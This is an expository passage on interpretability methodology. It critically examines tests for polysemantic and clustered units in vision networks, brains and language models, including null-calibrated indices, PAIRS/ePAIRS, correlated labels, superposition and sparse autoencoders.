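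Choosing which units to include can create a gap between clusters where none existed. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026), Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang trained artificial networks to choose between goods of different value. For each unit, they compared how much of its activity each of two variables explained, such as the value of the chosen good and the choice itself. Many of the units that responded to the task had activity that reflected a mixture of variables. When the researchers kept only strongly selective units, the differences in explained activity formed two separate peaks.

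Some of that separation comes from how the units were selected. If two variables are uncorrelated, the shares of a unit's variance that they explain cannot add up to more than 100%. A rule that kept only units with at least 90% of their variance explained by one variable would leave at most 10% for the other, so two peaks would appear even if the full set of units formed a continuum. Selecting the sparsest label profiles in a layer has the same effect.

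### The Polysemanticity Index

One way to deal with these problems is to compare every score with a null distribution made from randomised data. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* describes a measure that does this for the inputs of a single unit. The researchers applied it to channels in layer 3 and layer 4, the last two main blocks of ResNet-50.

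For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, using Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. CLIP turned each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and k-means sorted the patches into two to five groups, whichever number gave the best silhouette. The index combines three scores:

- S, for separation, is the average silhouette of the groups.
- Q, for class alignment, measures how much a patch's group reveals about the class of its photograph. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they match exactly.
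- D, for distinctness, compares the average of each group with 1,602 short texts. It is the gap between the best-matching text and the second best, averaged over the groups.

The researchers computed each score again on 20 randomised versions of the data, which gave a null mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then converted each score X into a number between 0 and 1 and multiplied the three results:

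z = (X − μ) / σ, X̂ = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), index = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a unit at chance on all three scores has an index of 0.125. The researchers multiplied the scores so that only units with all three kinds of evidence would rank highly. But a chance-level score only halves the product, so a unit with near-perfect separation and class alignment but chance-level distinctness would have an index close to 0.5, four times the chance value.

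The main result is the AUROC, which measures how well the index distinguishes real units from randomised ones. It is the probability that a real unit picked at random scores higher than a randomised unit picked at random, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Layer 4 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| Separation only | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Class alignment only | 0.934 | 0.890 |
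| Distinctness only | 0.874 | 0.820 |

The null distribution for separation cannot work as described. The researchers applied random rotations to the 50 lists of numbers to destroy any groups, but a rotation turns all the points together and preserves the distance between every pair. The silhouette depends only on these distances, so rotation doesn't change the silhouette of any possible grouping. Apart from rounding errors and the random starting centres of k-means, the null scores would all equal the real score. Then z would be 0, every unit would get a separation score of 0.5, and the AUROC would be about 0.5. The reported 1.000 must have another source, such as a difference between the program and its description. The full index includes the separation score, so the 0.987 is not reliable evidence that the groups are real.

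The null distribution for class alignment works as described, but it tests for the wrong thing. The researchers shuffled the group assignments among the patches, which breaks any link between groups and classes. Groups of patches unrelated to the unit would also show more class alignment than this null, because CLIP places photographs of the same class close together.

A rough calculation shows how much same-class pairs can raise the score. Among 50 random photographs from 200 classes, about six pairs share a class. Suppose k-means forms two groups of 25, keeping every same-class pair together. Shuffling gives each pair a 51% chance of being split, so about three pairs are split, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Each split pair lowers the alignment by the same amount, so the alignment of the unshuffled groups is about 2.5 standard deviations above the shuffled average. This converts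 to a score of 0.92. If CLIP separates one of the six pairs, the score is still 0.84.

A disentangled unit can pass this test too. If a unit responds to dogs in general, and its patches fall into groups by breed, the groups will match the ImageNet classes well. The distinctness score should catch such cases, and the researchers cite channel 1721, which responds to dog faces and has a low score. But the score compares texts within each group, not between groups, so two groups that both clearly match "dog" would each have a large gap between their best and second-best matches. Those two matches could also be the same concept in different words, because the 1,602 texts are 267 concepts in six wordings each.

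These weaknesses affect the finding that units in layer 4 are more polysemantic than those in layer 3. The median unit in layer 4 had a higher index than three quarters of the units in layer 3. Layer 4 is closer to the output, where the network has to separate the ImageNet classes, so the top patches for its units may match those classes better even if the units carry no more concepts.

A sound null dataset must match the real data in everything except the property being tested. For separation, it could be a single cloud of points with the same mean, spread and correlations as the 50 patches. The researchers would first need to reduce each patch's 512 numbers to a few, because 50 points cannot determine the shape of a cloud in 512 dimensions. For class alignment, they could compare against 50 random patches or, more strictly, 50 patches of a single broad concept, such as dogs. Mixing the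 top patches of two disentangled units would show what index a truly mixed set receives. The researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure for each comparison, including choosing the number of groups.

### Swapping patches

The researchers also tested the groups by altering images, using ten layer 4 units with a high index. For each unit, they took an image that excited it, replaced the patch with the highest activation, and measured the change. Substituting another patch from the same group raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the unit's typical range. A patch from the unit's other group lowered it significantly, as did a patch from an unrelated unit. Pasting a patch from the same group elsewhere in the image had almost no effect on the activation at the original position.

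The unit's activation drops when a patch from one group is replaced with a patch from the other. This has been interpreted as evidence that the groups correspond to features the unit detects, but it is poor evidence that the unit detects several features. Both groups consist of patches that are among the 50 most exciting for the unit, so in an entangled unit a patch from either group should keep the activation high. The drop might occur because the new patch does not fit its surroundings, for example if foliage replaces part of a column in a photograph of a building. Pasting patches from both groups onto the same neutral background would remove this difference in surroundings. An entangled unit should then respond strongly to both groups and weakly to patches from neither.

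The index is also too unstable to rank units reliably. The ranking changes considerably between 40 and 50 patches per unit, even though the 50 include the same 40. When the researchers replaced CLIP's text encoder, the old and new distinctness scores of 200 units had a correlation of 0.21. The AUROC can still be high because it depends only on real units scoring above the randomised data, not on their order staying the same.

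### Random mixed selectivity

When the points are units, the null hypothesis must describe a layer without groups. One possibility is what neuroscientists call random mixed selectivity, in which each neuron responds to its own random combination of the variables in a task, so the response profiles fill the space without forming separate types. The alternative is a categorical population, in which the neurons fall into a limited number of types.

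Onken and colleagues stress that "categorical" and "mixed" are not opposites. They studied monkeys choosing between two juices, A and B, and a neuron in this task might respond to

a × (value of A) + b × (value of B)

If some neurons have (a, b) = (1, 0) and the rest have (0, 1), there are two groups and each neuron carries one variable. If some have (1, 1) and the rest have (1, −1), there are still two groups, but every neuron is mixed. If a and b vary continuously from neuron to neuron, there are no groups, and most neurons are mixed. Finding groups therefore does not show whether the neurons in them are mixed, and a layer of mixed neurons may have no groups.

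Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, introduced a test called PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity) for neurons in the parietal cortex of rats. It treats each neuron's profile as an arrow from the origin and has four steps:

1. Reduce each profile to a few numbers, such as eight, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the profiles vary most.
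2. For each neuron, find the k neurons whose arrows point in the most similar directions, and average the angles to them.
3. Take the median of these averages over all neurons. This is θ_data.
4. Fill a table of the same size with random numbers from a bell curve (Gaussian), and calculate its median angle in the same way. This is θ_random.

The index is

(θ_random − θ_data) / θ_random

The index is 0 if neighbours are as far apart as in the random data and approaches 1 as they become identical. If the median angle is 10 degrees in the real data and 40 in the random data, the index is 0.75. A negative index means the neurons are spread out more evenly than chance would produce. The test does not require the researcher to choose a number of clusters or to draw borders between them.

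Onken and colleagues applied PAIRS to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that is involved in choices. They used 2,380 cells with responses to the nine most common combinations of offer and choice, and recorded each cell's activity in 10-millisecond steps from half a second before the offer to one second after it. They reduced these profiles to eight numbers and compared them with 10,000 random tables. The PAIRS index was between 0.67 and 0.70 for every k from 2 to 39. They concluded that the cells form clear categories.

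Some of the profiles may belong to the same neuron, because Onken and colleagues report a dataset of 1,008 neurons and treat each neuron's two blocks of trials as separate entries. If a neuron's nearest neighbour is its own second recording, the angle between them would be small even if the population had no types. Such duplicates can't explain the whole result, because the index was just as high when computed from an average over 39 neighbours, where one duplicate has little influence.

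### Matching the shape of the cloud

A more serious problem is that the random data in PAIRS are spread equally in every direction, while real profiles usually vary much more in some directions than in others. When data vary mostly along one axis, most arrows point roughly along it, so the angles between neighbours are small even if there are no groups.

A single Gaussian cloud can have a high PAIRS index even though it has no groups. In a two-dimensional cloud ten times as long as it is wide, half of the arrows lie within 5.7 degrees of the long axis, compared with 45 degrees for a round cloud. At 5.7 degrees from the axis, the arrows are packed about five times as densely as in the round cloud, so the median angle between neighbours is about a fifth as large. The PAIRS index is then about 0.8, higher than in the orbitofrontal cortex.

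Onken and colleagues do not say that they matched their random data to the spread of the real profiles, so part of their index may reflect the shape of the cloud of profiles rather than clusters within it. As a control for their main clustering method, they shuffled the responses to each trial type among the neurons, and the apparent categories disappeared. But shuffling also removes the correlations between trial types that can make a cloud elongated, so this control does not show whether the categories came from real clusters or from an elongated cloud.

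The elliptical version of the test, ePAIRS, draws its random profiles from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the data. The covariance is how much the profiles vary on each measure and how strongly the measures vary together, so the random cloud is elongated in the same directions as the real one. If neighbours are still closer in the real data than in the random data, the elongation cannot be the reason.

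Yang and colleagues used ePAIRS on profiles of 26 numbers, which preserved 98% of the variation in their recordings. They generated 10,000 random populations and found that the real neurons had closer neighbours than expected by chance (p < 0.001). In simulations, the test detected groups when the data came from several Gaussian clouds but not when they came from one.

Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, applied ePAIRS to recordings from mice doing a memory task. The mice heard two tones, one second apart, and after another second had to lick if the tones were the same. The researchers recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. Each neuron's profile had 16 numbers, its average activity in four periods of the trial for each of the four pairs of tones. With three nearest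 neighbours, ePAIRS rejected the single Gaussian in both regions (p < 0.001), but not for activity recorded before the first tone.

They then fitted mixtures of Gaussian clouds to the profiles and chose the number of clouds with a criterion that penalises complexity. This gave four clusters in the prefrontal region and three in the parietal region. These numbers are less secure than the ePAIRS result because the fit allowed only clouds that line up with the 16 measures, so it could need several components to cover a single tilted cloud.

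A population can differ from a single Gaussian without containing separate groups. Onken and colleagues constructed an artificial population spread evenly along a curved band. The band has no gaps, but its points have closer neighbours than those in an elliptical cloud with the same covariance, so a population that varied continuously along a curve could also pass ePAIRS.

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of null to clusters instead of angles. For each neuron in the cortex of mice doing a visual task, they estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables, such as the side of the stimulus, the choice and the movement of the whiskers. The resulting profiles closely resemble label profiles. Within each area, they ran k-means on the profiles, chose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, and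 repeated this on random data with the same mean, covariance and number of neurons.

Only three areas had a significantly higher silhouette than the random data after correction for the number of areas tested. All three were primary sensory areas, one each for vision, hearing and touch. Sorting the neurons by cluster produced visible blocks of similar profiles in other areas, but the random data contained such blocks too. The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, where some of the researchers work.

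Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from several brain areas that had no clusters individually, and clusters reappeared. The areas specialise in different variables, so pooling them combines clouds of points with different centres. Pooling units from different layers of an artificial network could create clusters in the same way.

Osako and colleagues found groups in the parietal cortex of mice, whereas Raposo and colleagues had found none in the same area in rats. Osako and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference, because in theirs the same first tone could lead to either response, depending on the second tone. The disagreement shows that evidence of groups can depend on the conditions in which researchers measure the profiles. For an image classifier, the corresponding choice is which classes of images to use.

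### Testing label profiles

The same approach would work for the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, each with a profile of nine numbers:

1. Measure every profile twice, using separate images and a separate regression for each half. Scale the nine labels so that large parts of the dog do not dominate.
2. With the profiles from the first half, average each unit's angles to its three nearest neighbours, and take the median over all units.
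3. Generate 10,000 artificial layers, each with 2,048 profiles from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real profiles, and compute the same median for each.
4. Count how many artificial layers have a median as small as the real one. If fewer than 5% do, a single Gaussian is a poor description of the layer.

The mean matters because the angles are measured from the origin. If most units enlarge the head, all the arrows lean in that direction and the angles between them shrink. An artificial layer centred on zero would lack this effect, so the real layer would look clustered by comparison just because its mean is not zero.

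The median would miss small clusters. The average cluster that Wehrheim and colleagues found contains at most about 1.6% of the units, so even a very tight one would hardly change the median. To test an individual cluster, such as cluster 18, one would run the original hierarchical clustering on every artificial layer, with the same linkage rule and cut, and record the tightest cluster in each layer that is at least as large as the one being tested. One would use the tightest because the researchers could choose their examples from many clusters.

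To test whether measurement error had brought the units together, one could cluster the profiles from the second half separately and compare the result with the first clustering. Adjusted mutual information, which Onken and colleagues use, is a suitable measure for this comparison. It subtracts the agreement expected between two random groupings with the same cluster sizes.

A single Gaussian is a plausible alternative to separate clusters, because Wehrheim and colleagues found that the changes in each label are roughly normally distributed across the units. The units could still form groups, since changes that are normally distributed for each label can combine in a few typical ways. But if the clusters were no tighter than those in the artificial layers, cluster 18 would be one region of a continuous cloud, and its borders would depend on where the researchers cut the tree. Each of its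 units might still affect several labels, as expected under random mixed selectivity, but the units would not form a distinct type.

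## When the labels themselves go together

A unit that carries one concept can seem to carry two if the concepts tend to appear in the same images. Collecting more data does not remove this error, because the two labels are correlated.

### Testing one concept without the other

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 images contain concept A. Concept B appears in 400 of those 500 images and in 100 of the other 500. One unit fires whenever A is present, and a second unit fires whenever A or B is present.

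| Image contains | Number of images | Unit for A | Unit for A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 400 | fires | fires |
| A only | 100 | fires | fires |
| B only | 100 | silent | fires |
| Neither | 400 | silent | silent |

The unit for A fires on 80% of the images with B and 20% of those without it, so a label profile based on this difference would have a large entry for B. But B doesn't affect whether the unit fires once we hold A fixed, because the unit fires on every image with A and on no image without A.

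The unit for A or B fires on all the images with B and on 20% of those without it. Its overall difference of 80 points is close to the other unit's 60, and noise could easily hide the gap. The 100 images that contain only B separate the two units completely, while images that contain A don't help because both units fire on all of them. Researchers should therefore test each concept in the absence of the other. A unit that represents both concepts should respond to A without B and to B without A, while a unit that responds only when both are present represents their combination.

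The rule requires images that contain one concept without the other, and a strong correlation leaves few of them. A strong correlation also magnifies the effect of labelling errors. In the example, a labeller who misses A in 5% of the images with both concepts adds 20 images to the 100 that contain only B. The unit for A then fires on 17% of this group and seems to respond weakly to B. If B instead appeared in 495 of the images with A and in 5 images without A, the same error rate would add about 25 images to a group of 5. The unit would fire on 83% of them and look entangled.

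### Anatomy, data and instrument

Labels can be correlated because they have overlapping meanings or name overlapping body parts, because the concepts occur together in the data, or because the measuring instrument introduces the correlation. Any of these could explain why some of the ResNet-50 units that Wehrheim and colleagues studied seem to change a dog's snout, ears and head together.

Anatomy is the simplest explanation, since a larger head usually has a larger snout and larger ears. Moving the dog closer to the camera also increases all three areas together. If the dog becomes 10% taller and wider in the picture, every area grows by 21%, so this one change alters all three labels. Ears of 200 pixels, a snout of 300 and a head of 1,000 become 242, 363 and 1,210. Dividing the areas of the ears and snout by that of the head would reveal this, because the ratios stay at 0.2 and 0.3. Wehrheim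 and colleagues removed shifts, rotations and changes of scale in a separate analysis that tracks matching points between two images, but they computed the areas of the parts from each image separately, so a change of scale remains in the label profiles.

Differences between breeds in the data could produce the same mixture. Suppose dogs with long snouts also tended to have long ears in the images used to fit the regression from activations to style codes. A unit that responds only to snouts would then help predict ear length. The regression would give this unit coefficients that lengthen both snouts and ears, unless other units predicted ear length better.

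The method relies on an image generator whose style codes do not have separate entries for separate parts of a picture. Wehrheim and colleagues write that the space of style codes "is not regionally disentangled" and give this as the reason their method does not yet work for vision transformers, which represent regions of an image separately. Changing one unit moves the style code along one direction, which may alter the snout, ears and head regardless of what the unit responds to.

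A control with random directions would show how much of the mixture arises without the classifier. For each of the 2,048 units, one could take the difference between the style codes of two random images of the same breed, since an arbitrary direction might distort the image. One would scale this difference to the length of the unit's own change, because a larger change is likely to alter more parts. One would then apply these changes to the same 100 images, compute the label profile of each change, and count how many profiles fall as close to the centre of cluster 18 as those of the cluster's own units.

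If cluster 18 had 30 units and about 30 random directions fell equally close, dogs and the generator would be enough to explain the cluster, and it would not be evidence about ResNet-50. If only two or three random directions fell that close, the cause would have to be the classifier or the regression. One could decide between these by editing photographs so that the ears grow while the snout and the rest of the head stay the same, and recording how the unit's activation changes. This applies the rule from the first example to labels that vary in size and are rarely absent. It also tests the unit itself, without the regression or the style code.

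### Many units with the same mixture

If a network packed unrelated features together at random, different units would carry different mixtures. So when dozens of units in a cluster all change the snout, ears and head together, they seem more likely to share a single cause, such as a feature for head size. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) observes that researchers have mostly attributed the side effects of changing one feature to random superposition and have made little effort to find patterns in them.

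Nine labels allow few mixtures, which weakens the argument. There are 84 ways to choose three labels out of nine. If each of the 2,048 units changed three labels at random, about 24 units would share each combination, and the average cluster in ResNet-50 has at most about 32. Related labels are not strong evidence either. Six of the nine are the head or parts of it, so 20 of the 84 combinations, or 24%, contain only these. Repetition would be more informative with a longer list of unrelated labels. With 45 of them, there are 14,190 combinations of three, and most would have no unit.

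The argument also assumes that superposition combines features at random. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if it did, one could detect polysemantic units by training several networks and looking for groupings that differ between them. But in their toy models, whether features shared a direction depended strongly on whether they occurred together.

They built sets of correlated features, which are all present or all absent, and sets of anticorrelated features, of which at most one is present at a time. When there was enough room, the trained networks placed correlated features at right angles so they did not interfere. With less room, the networks placed them side by side, so that each feature raised the readout of the other. With even less room, the features merged into a single direction. Anticorrelated features tended to point in opposite directions, where each lowers the readout of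 the other and the ReLU at the output removes the negative value.

Merging two features can reduce a network's error when they occur together. Suppose that features a and b are always present together, that their values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the network has one dimension for both. If it stores only a and estimates b as zero, the total squared error averages 1/3 when the features are present. If it stores their sum and estimates each feature as half of it, the total squared error is (a − b)²/2, which averages 1/12. Merging therefore reduces the average error to a quarter, but the network can no longer recover a and b separately.

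These results partly support the argument from repeated mixtures. Elhage and colleagues imagine one set of features for animals, such as fur, ears and eyes, and another for buildings, such as corners, windows and doors. In a larger toy model with two correlated sets, the features within each set were nearly at right angles, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. By this pattern, an ear feature would be more likely to overlap with a window feature than with a snout feature. A direction that combines ears, snout and head would look more like merged features, which count as one feature, than like superposition. But the hidden layer in these models is linear, so the results concern directions, not units. The directions for ears and snout could be at right angles and still use the same two units after a rotation.

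### Superposition of related features

More recent work shows that superposition can also bring related features together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. Their features were 10,000 frequent words from Wikipedia articles, and each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. With 200 hidden units, related words such as sports terms formed clusters of similar directions. The clusters were weaker with 800 units but returned when training penalised large weights.

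Interference between correlated features can be useful. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas" too. If their directions overlap, "December" raises the readout for "Christmas", which usually moves it closer to the correct value. When all twelve months appear, as they might in a table of dates, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel. The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, and no two were at right angles. Even so, a linear readout recovered the months with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

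Overlapping directions also require smaller weights. If a network stores d features at full length and filters out the interference, the squares of its weights must add up to about d. If it keeps only the m directions along which the data vary most, they must add up to m. With 10,000 words and 200 hidden units, the totals are about 10,000 and 200, which is why a penalty on large weights favours the clusters.

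In a network with 800 hidden units, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as represented if a readout reached a score of 0.5. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a non-linear one. By this lenient standard, the network represented 4,595 words in 800 dimensions, which is superposition in the strict sense. Yet related words had similar directions. A cluster of units that all mix related labels could therefore reflect either superposition or a single common feature.

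The two sets of results differ partly because of the data. According to Prieto and colleagues, all the main directions of variation in the earlier correlated pairs were important, so the network lost information by merging them. In real text, a few directions capture much of the variation. The number of hidden units also matters. In an experiment with 12 features whose correlations followed a cycle, networks with fewer than six hidden units arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten units, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension. Shi and colleagues conclude that the arrangement depends on the features' statistics and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

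This work also shows that testing each concept in the absence of the other can miss a concept that the layer represents in context. The network with realistic text recovered "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with scores above 0.5 on ordinary passages, but the score was close to zero when one of these words was the only word in the input. The surrounding words improved the readout of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it, because the layer represents the word largely through the words around it.

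Superposition can also produce the same mixture of features in separately trained networks when their training data has the same correlations, so repetition across networks does not rule it out. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to represent seven classes in two dimensions. With independent inputs, the angles between the classes varied widely from one training run to the next. When they linked the inputs in pairs, the angles within each pair settled at 90 degrees, but the other angles still varied. When neighbouring classes in a cycle tended to be active together, nearly the same arrangement appeared in every run.

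How often a concept appears in the training data also affects how much its feature overlaps with others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small language models in which 12 features shared four dimensions, and varied the amount of data containing some of the features. They measured each feature's largest absolute overlap with any other. Rare features overlapped more, and their overlap fell towards the average as they became more common. A label for a rare concept may therefore look more mixed than one for a common concept in the same layer.

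### Mixtures made by the measuring network

Sparse autoencoders can create repeated mixtures of their own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with room for one feature on data containing two at right angles. When the two features were independent, it learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature was present in 20% of cases with the first and 10% of cases without it, the autoencoder mixed some of the second into the first, unless a strong penalty on activity prevented this. When the second feature was less likely in the presence of the first, the autoencoder mixed in a negative amount of the second, and the penalty did not prevent this. An autoencoder with room for both features learned them correctly despite the correlation.

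*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes how such an error can repeat. In its example, one feature is correlated with each of four others, which are not correlated with one another. When the autoencoder is limited to too few features at a time, its versions of those four each contain some of the shared feature but none of the other three. Someone who saw only this result might infer a common cause inside the network, but the correlations and the limit on the autoencoder together produce it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that its training method recovered features clearly only when their co-occurrence was below a threshold.

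Researchers can check this in a sparse autoencoder by adding features and seeing whether the mixture disappears. Chanin and colleagues added one feature to an autoencoder with 8,192 features, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, and continued training. The new feature responded to links to style sheets in the code of web pages. The existing feature that lost the most of this ingredient responded to "rel", an attribute that such links use. In a broader test, they added 64 features at a time and subtracted the change expected from random directions. The existing features changed most in narrow autoencoders, but some of the effect remained even with 65,536 features.

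### Evidence for a common cause

A feature for head size would be a quantity, and a quantity can produce an orderly pattern without superposition. Prieto and colleagues show this with a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear readout of the network's representations recovered a map of the country. Correlations could not have produced the map, because no two cities occurred together more often than any others. Instead, the network had learned each city's coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when only the directions for the coordinates were kept, and to 22.4% when those directions were removed.

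The same test could support or refute "head size" as the cause of a mixed cluster. One would find the direction in ResNet-50's activations that best predicts head size, then remove it from the change that each unit in the cluster produces. If head size is the common cause, the effects on the snout and ears should disappear along with the effect on the head. If the ears still change, the units also encode information about ears.

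### Words with several meanings

In language, the spelling of a word can be a common cause. A unit that is active for both a bank that lends money and the bank of a river seems to combine two unrelated concepts, but it may simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings from a collection of texts in which people had marked the meaning of each word. They then compared the activations of a layer's units at the chosen word in pairs of sentences:

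| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | two sentences about a financial bank | a financial bank and a river bank |
| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

The researchers tested nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, activations were most similar for the same word with the same meaning and least similar for unrelated words. The other two cases fell in between, with activations more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. A smaller test on modern Wikipedia sentences gave similar results.

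To compare the two influences, they computed a lexical ratio:

(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

Each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. If a shared word adds an amount w to the similarity and a shared meaning adds m, the ratio is (w − m)/(w + m). It is 1 when only the word matters, 0 when word and meaning matter equally, and negative when meaning matters more. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the two effects roughly add in this way.

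In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, with a small rise on the way. By the formula above, the word accounts for about 87% of the combined effect in the first layer and still about 65% in the last. In the model ELECTRA, by contrast, the ratio dropped to 0.25 in the seventh layer and then rose to 0.54 in the twelfth.

A high ratio in early layers is expected because language models begin by converting each token into a list of numbers that is the same whatever the word means in the sentence. For these lists alone, the ratio was already between 0.71 and 0.89. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the units do more than inherit the effect, because the ratio in the first layer exceeded this starting value in six of the eight models they compared. But the excess was usually small (0.735 against 0.713 in GPT-2), and BERT and ELECTRA showed none. In GPT-2, the ratio in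 every later layer was below the starting value. These results fit a simpler account, in which the model starts with a representation of the word and gradually adds its meaning in the sentence.

### Units that ignore the meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa also sorted individual units by how far apart their average activations were for two meanings of a word. They called a unit sense-selective if the averages differed by more than two standard deviations. They called it sense-blind if the averages differed by less than half a standard deviation and the unit was active enough. In every layer of the smaller models, fewer than 1% of units were sense-selective. They also looked for units that respond reliably to one word and not to others, without using the word's meanings in the search. In GPT-2, 67% of these units were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

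They then tested the groups by ablation, replacing the activations of 142 units in GPT-2 with their averages. The table shows the change in perplexity, a measure that is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

| Units ablated | Sentences with the first meaning | Sentences with the second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first meaning | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for the second meaning | +0.10 | +2.62 |
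| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating the units selective for the second meaning clearly harmed the predictions for that meaning and hardly affected those for the first. The result for the first meaning is less convincing, because ablating random units changed the perplexity by a slightly larger amount in the opposite direction. Ablating sense-selective units also affected the model's whole output three to five times as much as ablating the other groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

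Sparse autoencoders did not remove the problem. For words with several meanings, between 18% and 36% of the active features were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer, and an autoencoder with four times as many features gave similar results. This range does not measure how many features represent a word's spelling, because a sense-blind feature can be too general to identify any particular word. One was active for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and on 47.5% of all inputs. It may represent something unrelated to the two meanings, such as a grammatical property.

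Removing 20 directions that distinguish words from their synonyms reduced the lexical ratio by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B, and removing 50 made it negative. However, Ait Hou and Hwa also report that similarity rose for the same word with different meanings and fell for synonyms. These changes would increase the ratio's numerator, which contradicts the reported drop.

Distinguishing sense-selective units from sense-blind ones had modest practical value. A classifier that used sense-selective units in GPT-2 identified a word's meaning correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 88.3% for all units and 83.6% for sense-blind ones. Restricting edits of the model's knowledge to sense-selective units raised a score for preserving the other meaning from 0.519 to 0.540.

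Some units that appear polysemantic may only be responding to spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa found that about 57% of the input pairs that activated the same supposedly polysemantic unit shared a word, though this figure applies only to words with several meanings. They also corrected a standard polysemanticity score by subtracting an allowance for units that detect a particular word. The correction reclassified 6.5% of the flagged units in GPT-2's seventh layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider these figures lower bounds because they corrected only the 50 clearest detectors for each word. About nine in ten flagged units still counted as polysemantic after the correction, so the study does not show that most of them merely respond to spelling.

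### Is a word form a concept?

Ait Hou and Hwa describe features that ignore meaning as monosemantic for a word form, "not a *concept*". But if a concept is any property of the input that a person could name, "contains the word 'bank'" is a concept too. A unit that detects it is disentangled if the labels are words but entangled if they are meanings. Detecting the word is also useful, because the model must identify a word before it can determine what the word means. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that units that ignore meaning probably serve this purpose.

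Their main point does not depend on how we define "concept". A unit that detects the word "bank" carries one feature, whether or not we call that feature a concept, so its response to both meanings of the word is not evidence that two features share the unit.

Such a unit would still pass the test from the beginning of this section, because it responds to texts about finance without rivers and to texts about rivers without finance, as long as they contain "bank". When a third property might explain both responses, we also have to test each concept without that property. Here, we would use texts about finance that say "lender" instead of "bank" and texts about rivers that say "riverside". A unit that responds to both meanings will still respond to these texts, but one that detects only the word "bank" won't.

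## Superposition and the other causes of a mixed unit

Suppose a unit has passed all of these tests. It responds reliably to each of two unrelated concepts, such as dice and poetry, when the other is absent, and no shared word or other known property explains both responses. Superposition could produce such a unit, but so could several other arrangements, which predict different things about the rest of the layer or about the unit's responses to new inputs.

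| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Superposition | The layer represents more features than it has dimensions |
| Features not aligned with units | There are no more features than units, and a linear map separates them |
| Chance in training | Features share a unit even though other units are free |
| Non-linear code | The size of an activation affects which concept it stands for |
| Composite concept | Later layers use the combination itself |
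| Unnamed concept | A single property predicts the unit's response to new inputs |

Several of these causes can be present in the same layer. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from rotated features, from redundancy caused by noise in training, and from a shortage of dimensions.

### Codes and concepts that look mixed

If a feature is a direction, a larger activation means more of that feature. In a non-linear code, the size of the activation can change its meaning. For example, a unit might take the value 1 for dice, 2 for poetry and 0 for everything else. Poetry then has no direction of its own, because doubling the activation for dice gives the activation for poetry. One could test for such a code by gradually scaling up the activations for an image of dice and checking whether the network begins to respond as it does to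 poetry.

Whether a code counts as superposition can also depend on what we call a feature. Suppose three units, each with the value +1 or −1, encode eight concepts, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each concept has its own pattern, such as (+1, −1, +1), so each unit is positive for four of the eight. The dot product of the activations with a concept's pattern is 3 if that concept is present and at most 1 otherwise. Subtracting 2 and applying a ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, so the layer represents eight features in three dimensions.

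But the same layer could represent only three features, one per unit, like the digits of a binary number. This description is better if later layers use the digits individually, for instance if one digit alone determines part of the output. If later layers respond only to complete patterns, it makes more sense to treat the eight concepts as the features.

A composite concept can be a step in a calculation. One way to multiply two numbers x and y is to use

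xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The product of x and y can be written as xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A network can approximate the squares with a few ReLU units, some of which respond to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find units that respond to both, although there are only two quantities to represent. A rotation could recover x and y, but the sum and difference are more helpful for understanding how the network multiplies.

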